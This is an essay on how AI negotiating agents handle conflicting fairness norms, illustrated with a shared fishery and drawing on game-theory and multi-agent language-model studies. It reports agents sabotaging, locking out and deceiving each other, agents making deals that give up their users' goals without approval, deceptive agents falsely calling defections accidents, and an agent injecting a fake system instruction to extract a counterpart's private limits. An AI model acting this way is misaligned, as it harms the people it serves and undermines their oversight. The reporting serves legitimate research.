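Stastny and colleagues then made the tit-for-tat agent norm-adaptive by giving it a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one. The agent picks one function from its set, at random or by preference, and cooperates according to it. When its partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is following a different welfare function. If so, the agent draws again from its own set and continues with the one it draws. It punishes only if it detects a real defection.

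If the two agents' sets of acceptable rules overlap, repeated drawing will eventually give both agents the same rule, and neither will then have a reason to draw again. When both agents accept the same two rules and draw with equal chances, half of all draws match, so agreement takes two draws on average. When the sets share no rule, no draw can match, and in the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game, coordination failed only in this case.

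The scores for the bargaining Coin Game show how much one flexible agent can do.

| | Second accepts utilitarian only | Second accepts inequity-averse only | Second accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First accepts utilitarian only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First accepts inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First accepts both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In the pairing that scored 0.12, making only the first agent flexible raises the score to 0.91, and making only the second flexible raises it to 0.69.

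Finding a shared rule by trial and error would be riskier at the lake than in these games, where a failed round doesn't affect the next one. Suppose A accepts division by need or an equal split, B accepts division by past use or an equal split, and each picks one of its two rules at random every season. Both pick the equal split a quarter of the time. Otherwise, their claims add up to 55 or 60. There is a 42% chance that the first three attempts all fail, and by then the lake has at most 30 fish left and may be empty. The systems would do better to tell each other their picks before the boats go out, provided that each believes the other.

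But a flexible agent, one that accepts both rules, can be exploited, because it ends up following whichever rule a stubborn partner insists on. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, ignoring payoffs lost to early mismatches, two flexible agents average (3, 1.5). If only the first insists on its favourite, the payoffs are (4, 1), and if only the second does, they are (2, 2). If both insist, they get nothing. Each agent therefore does best to insist against a flexible partner and to be flexible against a stubborn one, as in Chicken, the game where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Choosing which norms a system should accept is thus also a bargaining problem, in which each region would prefer its neighbour to buy the flexible system.

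Stastny and colleagues also derive a limit on how well an agent can do without opening itself to exploitation. Let the first player hold out for Bach and the second for Stravinsky. The first cannot get more than 2 against such a partner, because it would then have a reason to abandon the Stravinsky arrangement, which would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second cannot get more than 1. The limit is therefore (2, 1), where each side gets only what it would have had by giving in. They state this limit for any two conflicting rules, but the proof works only when each agent's rule favours its own side, as it does here and probably would at the lake.

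### Limiting the damage without agreeing on fairness

Later theorists have asked how much of the harm from conflict the parties can avoid if they never agree on a rule. They use safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the terms of a conflict that leaves no party worse off, however the conflict would have gone. For example, two states about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the land as a war would, without the destruction.

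*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers computer programs that can read each other's code. If the programs' default ways of playing would lead to a wasteful outcome, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both sides as the default. If the sets overlap, a fixed procedure picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs play their defaults. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate up to the point where each side gets its worst payoff among all the efficient outcomes.

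In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, this point is (2, 1). Two renegotiating programs therefore get at least as much as two stubborn agents could get at best in the 2021 analysis. The result is still wasteful, because the players could get the same payoffs by going to Bach together a third of the time, to Stravinsky together a third of the time, and to different concerts the rest of the time.

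At the lake, the guarantee depends on which agreements are open for discussion. If these are only the two splits of 30 and 20, each region is sure of 20, and ten fish a season go to waste. If any division of the 50 is allowed, a region's worst efficient outcome is no fish, so the guarantee is worthless. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that each side can read the other's program exactly and is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. Neither condition would be easy to arrange between two governments' AI systems.

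*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses binding commitments instead of readable code. The players agree to settle their conflict through a stand-in game with the same strategic structure but better payoffs. In one of the paper's versions of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. In the stand-in game each loses only 2, and every other outcome is at least as good for both drivers as in the original. Since the structure is unchanged, each driver should expect the other to be just as bold in the stand-in game. Both can therefore accept it without agreeing on who would have swerved.

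Under the paper's conditions for games with side payments, the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game has an improvement, but only the first player gains from it. At best, the payoffs rise from (0, 0) to (2, 0) for a mismatch and from (2, 2) to (3, 2) for Stravinsky. The second player's payoffs cannot change without breaking the game's structure. A safe improvement can therefore still look unfair to an egalitarian.

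Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a remedy for this in which the players commit to always choosing the outcome with the highest total and then paying each other so that each ends up with what the stand-in game gave it. Any surplus goes to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance, and the players share the price equally. At the lake, the regions would always catch 50 a season and would sell in advance the right to any fish that a breakdown in their talks would have wasted. Both regions would gain as long as someone thought a breakdown possible and was willing to pay for that right. The scheme needs commitments that neither region can break and a buyer who cannot influence the talks.

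Several safe improvements are usually available, and the parties may prefer different ones. In tests on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each size, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that side payments made improvements available much more often but tended to make the choice between them harder. Breakdown at this stage would do less harm than before, because the parties would just play the game they would have played anyway.

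### How language models settle

None of this theory describes how current AI systems behave when nobody has given them a rule. In several recent experiments, language models reached agreements more easily than they reached good ones. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) had models negotiate as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks and judged their deals partly by the Nash product. Claude struck an efficient deal 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 14.5%, but for both models only about 8% of deals were also fair, even though a split of 72 to 28 would have counted as fair.

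Splitting things equally is one easy way to agree. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents shared resources needed for different projects, and in 12.5% of rounds they asked for identical amounts. Nearly half of these rounds ended suboptimally, because the projects needed different things and the agents hadn't asked each other about those needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally in 15.9% of rounds and GPT-5 Mini in 10.7%. At the lake, this habit would have saved the fish, but it would have ignored both the poor villages and the historic fleet.

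Breakdowns were much more common in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where 330 of 1,080 trials ended without agreement. Agents with fairness-oriented goals generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive agents. Agreement was also less common when traffic was equally dense on both sides, which is surprising if symmetric problems are easier to solve. Perhaps heavier traffic on one side gives the other an obvious reason to wait, whereas equal queues need an arbitrary tie-breaker, such as a coin flip, which the agents may not have considered.

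The clearest contrast to the 2021 results comes from *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), in which different models played a version of the concert game against each other. In eleven of twelve pairings, they settled mostly or entirely on the first player's favourite, whichever model went first, although the second player had information showing that the other option would give it a higher payoff. The favourite was also listed first, so the models may just have picked the first option. Either way, a shared habit prevented the breakdown without a theory of fairness. However, the models had no fairness rules of their own to uphold. A ministry that has told its system to claim fish by need is unlikely to give up ten fish every season because the treaty lists its neighbour first.

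## Mistaking a different norm for hostility

Misprediction can make two systems miss a deal that both would have accepted.

The mistake usually has two steps. First, an agent that knows little about its counterpart assumes the counterpart is like itself and will accept whatever it would accept. Then, when the counterpart does something unexpected, the agent considers why it would do the same thing itself. If the only reason it can find is a wish to cheat, it concludes that the counterpart is cheating.

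### One final offer

Suppose the two regions must divide a season's catch of 50 fish, and system B makes one final offer. If system A refuses, both fleets stay in port. A's fairness rule is to reject any offer below 20. B has no such rule and would take 10, since 10 fish are better than none. B is sure that A would accept 20 and sees an 80% chance that A would accept 10.

If B offers 20 fish, it is sure to keep 30. If it offers 10, it keeps 40 if A accepts and nothing if A refuses. B estimates an 80% chance that A will accept, so it expects 0.8 × 40 = 32 fish from the lower offer. B therefore offers 10, A refuses, and the regions lose a season's catch that could have given A 20 fish and B 30.

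B's arithmetic was correct, and its only error was to use a probability of 80% when the true figure was zero. A slightly smaller error would have done no harm, because the low offer looks better only if B's estimate times 40 is more than 30, which requires an estimate above 75%. At 70%, B would have been nearly as wrong about A, but it would have offered 20, A would have accepted, and B would never have discovered its mistake.

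The further apart the two norms are, the less confidence B needs to make the mistake. If *m* is the smallest offer that B considers safe, the low offer looks better to B once it puts the probability that A would take 10 above (50 − *m*) ÷ 40. If *m* is 12, B would have to be more than 95% sure. If *m* is 30, anything above 50% is enough.

A could announce its minimum beforehand, but B may not believe it, because a system that would accept 10 also has an incentive to make the same announcement.

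When A refuses B's offer of 10 fish out of 50, each system mistakes the other's norm for hostility. A would make such an offer only to exploit a neighbour, so it takes B for an exploiter. B sees that A gave up 10 fish to leave B with nothing, which B would do only out of spite. If A then overfishes next season to punish B, B has a real breach to complain about. The tit-for-tat agents that Stastny and colleagues trained made this mistake when they punished partners for following a different rule of fairness.

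An agent that makes the first mistake can still avoid the second if it responds to a surprise by trying to find out what rule the other agent is following, though people often don't do this.

### Predicting foreigners

In the investment game, an investor receives 10 units of money and sends any part of it to a recipient. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the recipient returns as much as they like. For *In Wrong Anticipation* (2016), Goerg, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues had 400 students in Germany, Israel and Palestine play the game with compatriots and with foreigners, and asked the recipients how much they expected to get.

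The table gives averages from the first of two studies, leaving out the Germans.

| Investor and recipient | Recipient expected | Investor sent |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian to Palestinian | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Israeli to Israeli | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Israeli to Palestinian | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| Palestinian to Israeli | 3.7 | 6.2 |

Recipients predicted fairly well how much their compatriots would send, but they expected about the same from foreigners and were badly wrong. A Palestinian who expected 6.9 units from an Israeli and got 2.9 could easily have taken this for discrimination, but Israelis didn't send each other much more. In the second, larger study, Israelis sent 4.1 units to Palestinians and 4.3 to each other.

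This is good evidence for the first step, though some results held up better than others. In the second study, Israelis again expected far too little from Palestinians, but the Palestinians' overestimate shrank to about one unit and was no longer statistically significant. German recipients in that study underestimated even other Germans. Goerg and colleagues infer the second step, warning that such errors can lead people to misread foreigners' motives. Participants learned the results only at the end, so nobody could retaliate.

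People also misjudge foreigners by relying on reputation. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, ran a contest with 12,863 people from 51 countries. Players could spend money to try to take an opponent's money or to protect their own, and they knew only the opponent's country. On average, they spent almost the same on defence as on attack, so they judged the overall level of danger about right. But they tended to defend most strongly against people from the countries whose citizens attacked least (a correlation of −0.44).

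Players defended more against people from rich countries and from countries with a long record of international conflict, although neither wealth nor past conflict predicted how aggressively those people played. When Romano and colleagues compared pairs of countries, they found larger misjudgements where the countries differed more in norms, values and attitudes. Geographical distance made no clear difference.

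The Max Planck Society's *Clichés about nations govern our actions* describes a similar pattern among 1,200 people from six countries who played a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Participants expected a lot of cooperation from Japanese players, who cooperated little, and not much from Israelis, who were quite willing to cooperate.

Designers could easily build either error into a system at the lake. The system could judge its neighbour's catches by its own region's customs or rely on descriptions of the neighbouring country in its training text. Neither is a good guide to an AI system, because a model's country of origin predicted little about cooperation in Affonso's games.

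### Punishing the people who cooperate

Societies differ in whom they punish as well as in what they expect. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) measured this with 1,120 students in 16 cities, who played ten rounds in groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens for every token put in. Each token contributed therefore cost its owner 0.6 tokens and gave the other three 1.2 in total.

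In one version of the experiment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay one token to take three away from another player. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they also punished people who had contributed the same amount or more, and just as harshly. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment.

Without punishment, students in Boston and Muscat contributed about the same, 9.3 and 10 tokens respectively. With punishment, contributions rose to 18 tokens in Boston but stayed about the same in Muscat, at 9.9. Across all 16 cities, contributions with punishment ranged from 29% of the tokens in Athens to 90% in Boston, and they tended to be lower where antisocial punishment was higher (rank correlation −0.90). In five cities, the option to punish made no significant difference to cooperation.

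Revenge is the best-supported explanation for why players fined generous partners. Players never learned who had punished them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess who was responsible, and high contributors were the obvious suspects. Players punished cooperators more after being punished themselves in the previous round. But Herrmann and colleagues list other possible motives, including resentment of do-gooders, suspicion of unusual generosity and a wish for everyone to behave alike. Some players may have meant to encourage a partner to give more. A player who loses three tokens can't tell which motive was behind the fine.

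The same confusion could arise at the lake without any revenge. Suppose B's region penalises every departure from the agreed catch of 25, up or down, because its fish processors need a predictable supply. After a poor winter, A takes only 20 to help the stock recover, and B penalises it. A gave up part of its catch to benefit both regions, so it will probably interpret the penalty as an attack.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law is weaker. With only 16 cities, these correlations can't establish a cause. The players in each group also came from the same city, so Herrmann and colleagues measured how much local habits of punishment differ but didn't test what happens when people with different habits play together. A Boston student in a Muscat group would presumably have been more surprised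 by a fine than the locals were.

### Accidents and excuses

Language models face the same problem when a partner makes an unexpected move. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had two copies of Gemma 3, a small Google model, play a prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds. They reversed 10% of all moves at random, so a partner's defection could be either deliberate or accidental.

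In one game without messages, an agent defected in round 6 to test its partner. The two then retaliated out of step, with one returning to cooperation just as the other defected. By round 20, each had concluded the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end. Across all games without messages, agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation after a mutual defection only 9% of the time. When they could send each other messages, the figure rose to 22%, because an agent could say it meant to cooperate in the next round.

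Messages also let cheats explain away their defections. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and some claimed they had defected by accident. In the two-player game, deception didn't benefit them in the long run, because a partner could stop cooperating with them. It did benefit them in a four-player game about a shared apple harvest, where some players must stop harvesting to keep the resource clean. A lone deceiver among three well-meaning agents earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while the score of each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38.

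The apple game is closer to a fishery with several fleets, where a fleet that stops cooperating with a cheat necessarily stops cooperating with everyone else too.

An accident and a different norm look alike from outside, but a claim about a norm is easier to check. If B says that it fishes to a fixed quota of 25, it should take 25 in good years as well as bad ones. If it takes 35 when the lake is full, A can stop believing the claim. If B instead blames accidents, A can't use that explanation to predict B's catch in any particular season, and may need many seasons to show that the accidents are too frequent or too convenient.

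### Telling a model that its partner is similar

Another way to prevent wrong guesses is to tell agents something about each other before they start. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid 2 points each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector got 3 and its partner got 0. The prompt stated that the other agent's decision-making was similar to the model's own by some percentage between 0 and 100.

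When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six of the nine models, from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. Each had fully switched to cooperating by a score somewhere between 60% and 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, and never cooperated at higher scores. Each rate comes from only ten answers.

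The models that switched often treated the similarity score, *s*, as the chance that the partner would choose as they did, and assumed that the partner would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns 2*s* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better once *s* exceeds 50%. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that its choice could not affect the partner's, in which case defecting always earns one point more than cooperating. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right, so two capable systems could receive the same score and act in opposite ways.

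Wording also affected cooperation. When Kundu and colleagues gave the same information as a percentage of difference, Gemma 4 cooperated only at 0% difference, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether. DeepSeek cooperated slightly less, and Gemini hardly changed.

In Chicken, Gemma always swerved at higher levels of similarity to the other driver but never did when the prompt put similarity at 0%. The likely reasoning is that a completely different driver will do the opposite of whatever Gemma does, so it is safe to drive straight. Two copies of Gemma given that prompt would crash. A region that described its neighbour's system as entirely foreign might therefore make its own system more aggressive.

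Telling a model that its partner is similar can also create unfounded trust. Kundu and colleagues told models that some similarity scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which can't predict how an agent will behave. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised these scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. A vendor's claim that two systems are "95% compatible" could create similar trust, regardless of what the vendor had measured.

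Models nearly always rated another model as very similar to themselves after reading its answers and reasoning on several tests. They did so even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-level questions on which the models' answers often differed. This result is the closest to the first step of misprediction.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this mistake helped the models. They averaged 1.62 points when they played with their own inflated similarity ratings from that exam, and 1.02 when they played with scores based on how often their answers agreed. Believing that the partner thinks alike helps when both players do well by making the same choice, but it hurts in the final-offer example, where B loses the deal because it thinks A is like itself. Similarity scores also worked less well when three players shared a public good. DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated at most 42% of the time and Claude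 never did, so the scores may be of little help when a resource has many users.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

The most realistic experiment on misread motives is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three instances of the same model each had to rewrite a shared piece of software in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model tested.

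The agents were only following their own users' instructions, but in doing so they undid each other's work. Each agent soon noticed this and quickly assumed that the others were doing it on purpose. They then began to sabotage each other while protecting their own work, which made the suspicion correct. They locked each other out, disrupted each other's programs and disguised what they were doing.

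Anthropic distinguishes four outcomes: one agent wins by force, all but one give up, all three agree on a truce, or the conflict is still going after four hours. Most episodes with two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, ended by force or were still going after four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Claude Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

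The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some of them, one instance of Mythos 5 shut the others out before later reversing this and making peace. Anthropic warns that a more capable model can take forceful action faster without being any better at coordinating. An agent on a computer can often restore what it has broken, but a system at the lake that overfished for two seasons before it understood its neighbour could not undo the damage.

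Truces became possible when the agents recognised that the others had conflicting orders and meant no harm. Many then left written apologies where the others would find them, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic suspects that success depends on whether a model considers how the others see the situation and whether it is willing to stop and defer to a person when its instructions are ambiguous. Anthropic did not vary these factors separately, so this is a plausible reading of the transcripts.

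The three agents were also identical apart from their instructions. Assuming that others think as you do is generally unreliable, but it works well with copies of yourself. An instance of Mythos 5 that apologises and cleans up can expect another instance to take the apology as it would. A model from another developer may respond differently, as may Opus 4.6, which tended to keep escalating. A mixture of models would not necessarily do worse, since identical agents can also share a bad habit, as when Anthropic's agents flooded a common job queue with requests. But the experiment can't show how often differently aligned systems would make peace.

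### Agreements that give up a principal's goal

In several episodes, instances of Mythos 5 settled the matter with a tournament. They agreed to measure how well the software ran in each language and let the winner take over the project. The agent working in Rust expected to win this seemingly fair contest because Rust is known for its speed. It called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself not to be seen choosing a convenient measure. The Rust agent won, and the losers handed over the project and abandoned what their users had asked for.

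As with the fairness rules at the lake, the choice of test largely decided who would win. The losers had agreed to the rule, so they had no grounds to complain within the tournament, but their users had not agreed to it. A user might have chosen a slower language because it was the only one their staff could maintain, and a speed test doesn't measure that.

In the agents' defense, the project could only end up in one language, so at least two users had to be disappointed, and stopping the sabotage was clearly worthwhile. But the agents could have stopped and left the choice of language to the users, as agents in other episodes did when they asked for a human. Both outcomes count as truces, so we can't judge from a high rate of truces how well the agents served their users.

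A human negotiator normally has a mandate and needs approval to exceed it. An AI system at the lake would need a similar mandate. Otherwise, A and B might end a series of retaliations by agreeing that B will take 20 fish a season instead of 25, and B's region would lose a fifth of its catch to a deal that its ministry never approved. If the ministry only checked for disputes, it would miss the deal because the dispute would be over.

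## What language and cultural instructions do to negotiations between models

A ministry that limits what its AI system may agree to has to write that limit down, probably in its own language and perhaps with advice on how to bargain. Both the language and the advice can change the outcome of a negotiation, even when the model and the stakes stay the same. The advice has fairly consistent effects, but those of the language vary between experiments.

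### How to read a negotiation study

Suppose region A wants to buy part of region B's catch for one season. B's ministry has told its system to accept no less than 40,000 euros, and A's ministry has told its own to pay no more than 60,000. Neither system has access to the other's limit. They take turns making offers until one accepts, one ends the talks or they run out of turns. Any price between the limits leaves both regions better off, so the regions have a gain of 20,000 euros to divide and lose all of it if the talks fail.

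Many experiments with language models have roughly this structure. Researchers measure how often the agents agree, how they divide the gain and how many turns they take, but each of these figures can be misleading on its own. If A's system closes nine deals in ten and keeps 8,000 euros of the gain each time, it earns an average of 7,200 per attempt. A tougher system that closes five in ten and keeps 12,000 averages only 6,000, although its prices look better. A high agreement rate can even be a bad sign, because it may include deals that a system's ministry ruled out, such as paying 65,000. Short talks may mean that the two sides agreed quickly or that one of them left early.

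### Warm and dominant instructions

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in 2026) reports the largest study of bargaining advice, a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents played each other in 180,098 negotiations, some over a single price and others over several terms of a lease or job contract. All agents ran on the same model, so they differed only in their instructions. GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

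Warm agents closed more deals than cold ones. In negotiations over several issues, they earned less per deal but more overall, because fewer of their negotiations failed. Dominant agents got better terms in the deals they closed, but their conversations were longer and broke down more often. In negotiations over a single price, they still gained more than submissive agents, even counting the failed negotiations.

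Warmth in this sense is a matter of tone, so an agent can be warm without being generous. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a successful agent called "Therapist 2.0", which was instructed to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to be ruthless, and its counterparts routinely walked away.

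The competition can't show that warmth itself caused the better results, because people who wrote warm instructions may also have written otherwise better ones. Each negotiation was also a single encounter. Two agents that fail to agree on the price of a chair lose only that sale, but two regions that fail to agree on a catch may also lose part of next season's stock, so dominance would presumably work less well in negotiations over the lake.

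One of the best agents at claiming value sent its counterpart a message disguised as a system instruction, a trick that did not depend on tone. It asked for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final one, and promised that it would not see the reply. Other agents often fell for this and revealed their limits, and they rated the experience among the worst in the competition. A ministry's private limit is therefore useful only if its system can keep it secret.

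### The same negotiation in another language

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four models negotiate in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, all date from 2024 or earlier. Each game paired two different models, and every pairing played each of three games 30 times per language, for a total of 4,320 games.

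In the ultimatum game, with 100 units to divide, the second player accepted 93.1% of the time in English, 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The difference from English was statistically significant for Punjabi and Gujarati but not for Hindi. Opening offers averaged 38 units in Punjabi, compared with 43 in English. The Gujarati offers were as high as the English ones, so lower offers can't explain the lower acceptance rate in Gujarati.

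These refusals probably reduced payoffs less than the acceptance rates suggest. A failed game leaves both players with nothing, so with 84.4% of offers accepted in Gujarati, the two average payoffs should add up to about 84. They add up to 94, compared with 98 in English. Perhaps some second players refused the offer and made a counter-offer that the first player accepted.

In another game, the players swapped two kinds of resources. They traded about 18.7 units per game in the Indian languages and 16.05 in English, which Sinha and colleagues interpret as richer exploration in a cooperative task. But a player's score was the number of units it held at the end, so the extra trade couldn't raise the players' combined total of 60. Neither player's payoff changed significantly.

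The remaining game was a sale with a gain of 20 units to divide. Changing the language moved the average division by only about one unit, while changing the model could move it by nearly 20. As a seller in English, GPT-4o got 19.1 to 20 units, and GPT-3.5 got less than one. In Gujarati, GPT-4o got 13.3 to 16.5, and GPT-3.5 on average sold below its own minimum price, though those sales still count as agreements.

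*Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (Eom and Khandwekar, 2026) found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. Two instances of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled in either English or Korean over 12 items from American classified ads. The buyer was told to be cooperative, told to be headstrong, or given neither instruction, and in half the runs the seller urgently needed cash. Across 430 valid negotiations, the agents reached a deal 52.5% of the time in English and 77.3% in Korean.

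Cooperative buyers closed 98.6% of their deals in both English and Korean, so the whole difference between the languages came from the other buyers. Agreement rose from 34.0% in English to 59.7% in Korean for headstrong buyers, and from 25.0% to 73.6% for buyers without a persona. In English, even headstrong buyers agreed more often than buyers without a persona. Each agent had a private target price, and the targets were far enough apart that a deal required at least one agent to give way. Buyers without a persona often treated their target as a hard limit and walked out, typically within eight turns. The headstrong instruction at least told buyers to concede when they would otherwise lose the deal.

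The buyers' opening offers were almost the same in both languages, and the difference arose later. As a fraction of the distance between the two targets, sellers conceded 0.35 more in Korean than in English, while buyers conceded 0.09 less.

Agreed prices were also lower in Korean. Eom and Khandwekar warn against reading much into this, because only completed deals have a price, and the language affects which negotiations end in a deal. This is much less of a problem for the cooperative buyers, who nearly always reached a deal in both languages. On a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's, their average price still fell from 0.94 in English to 0.70 in Korean when the seller was in no hurry, and from 0.75 to 0.43 when the seller was in a hurry.

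A repeat with Qwen3.7 Flash, an Alibaba model, gave weaker support. Agreement was 13.9 points higher in Korean, but the confidence interval extended to zero, and in 12 of the Korean runs the agents used only English.

| Study and game | Agreement in English | Agreement in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, ultimatum | 93.1% | 84.4% to 88.3% |
| Same study, resource exchange | 90.8% | 90.4% to 92.4% |
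| Same study, sale | 97.1% | 98.8% to 100% |
| Eom and Khandwekar, sale with Gemini | 52.5% | 77.3% |
| Same study, sale with Qwen | 34.7% | 48.6% |

In the table, the two studies seem to conflict less. Agreement was clearly lower outside English only in the ultimatum game. In the sale, it was at least slightly higher outside English in both studies, so the kind of game may matter more than the language. However, the sale results in Sinha and colleagues' study cover 350 English games but only 308 Punjabi ones, out of 360 planned for each. If the missing games were failed negotiations, agreement in the sale would also be lower in Punjabi than in English.

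### Shared pools in English and Vietnamese

Managing a commons takes restraint as well as haggling over prices. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compared English with Vietnamese in a public goods game, which tests restraint. In each of ten rounds, three copies of a model each decided whether to put 10 units into a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.1, 2 or 2.9 and divided equally.

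Cooperation tended to start higher in English and decline more slowly. When the prompt told the agents to be cooperative, the gap between the languages reached 29 percentage points. The gap was widest for GPT-4o, but Mistral Large, a French model, cooperated at almost the same rate in both languages. Agents told to be selfish contributed almost nothing in either language. The averages come from only six to ten runs per model, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

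Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model, showed the reverse pattern in a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, found that it cooperated more in Vietnamese than in English or Arabic. Letting the agents exchange messages made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English tests, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. GPT-4o generally became slightly less cooperative with messages in all three languages. It also did worse with messages in a version of the concert game, where talking should have made it easier for the two players to meet. Those results varied a lot between runs.

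Some of these differences may come from the translations. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports 10,000 prisoner's dilemma games run with five newer models in five languages, using existing prompts. The Arabic and Chinese prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. A model that took this literally might try to increase its penalties. Han and colleagues therefore treat the five versions as different prompts, not as translations of the same one.

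They also multiplied every penalty by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000. This changed cooperation substantially, often in opposite directions for different models, even though in theory it should make no difference, just as a fishing quota is the same in kilograms and in tonnes. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt told them they were selfish than if it told them they were cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative. A ministry could change how its system responds to an instruction just by stating the quota in a different unit.

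### Agents trained on national surveys

Telling a model to speak Thai does not necessarily give it the values of people in Thailand. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, tried to train models directly on such values. They used World Values Survey responses to build agents for eight countries, including the United States, China, Iraq and Thailand. If 30% of a country's respondents chose an answer, about 30% of the training examples for that question expressed it. A language model rewrote the multiple-choice answers as ordinary text, producing about 150,000 examples in total.

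Two of these agents then negotiate over a question that divides their countries. Each starts with a few written guidelines that express its core values, and gives them equal weight. In every round, a program calculates weights at which neither agent could gain by changing its own alone. Each agent then looks for a new guideline that would score higher against the other's current position. The score is proportional to

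5 × consistency + 5 × acceptance + 2 × novelty

Consistency is how similar the new guideline's text is to the agent's original one, and acceptance is how similar it is to the other agent's guidelines. Novelty rewards an agent for not repeating itself. The negotiation ends when neither agent can find a better guideline.

"Consensus" here means this end state, and the two sides may still disagree about a good deal. In one example, agents for the English-speaking and African-Islamic cultures both ended with about 62% of their weight on respect for sovereignty, while other values, such as human rights, received less weight.

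Zhang and colleagues judge the results with two measures. The first is based on how predictable each agent finds the other's answers, and it averaged 84% for their method and about 40% for two simpler ones. The paper treats higher figures as better, but its formula divides the final gap between the agents by the initial gap, which would make lower figures better, so the reported figures are presumably the reduction in the gap. The second measure is the share of ten basic values on which an agent kept its original position. It was 56% for their method and 50% for the others, so even the best method changed an agent's position on more than four values in ten.

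Open debate was one of the simpler methods, and its failure may be the most useful result for the lake. In debates between the American and Thai agents, the outcome drifted towards the American position. This fits the tilt towards American answers that Haslett and colleagues found in all 20 of their models. An apparent compromise may just be one agent reverting to what its underlying model learned before it was trained on a national survey.

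The framework compares texts and does not allocate anything, so both regions' systems could put most of their weight on "fair use of the lake" and still send out boats for 30 fish each. A later version, *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), adds studies with human judges and trains models on the negotiations, which reduces the cultural distance between the models by up to 95.53%. That might make agreement easier, but a region that chose its system to apply its own values may not want those values trained away.

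### Language, persona and culture as separate causes

It is hard to tell from these experiments what caused a change in behaviour. Sinha and colleagues told the agents in the Indian languages, "You speak and bargain only in [language]", but gave the English agents no such instruction. The instruction sets a language, but it may also suggest a character to play. When the researchers reworded it or wrote it in the language's own script, acceptance in Gujarati and Punjabi stayed below the English rate, so the exact wording probably doesn't explain the result. An English control group with the same instruction would have shown whether the instruction had an effect.

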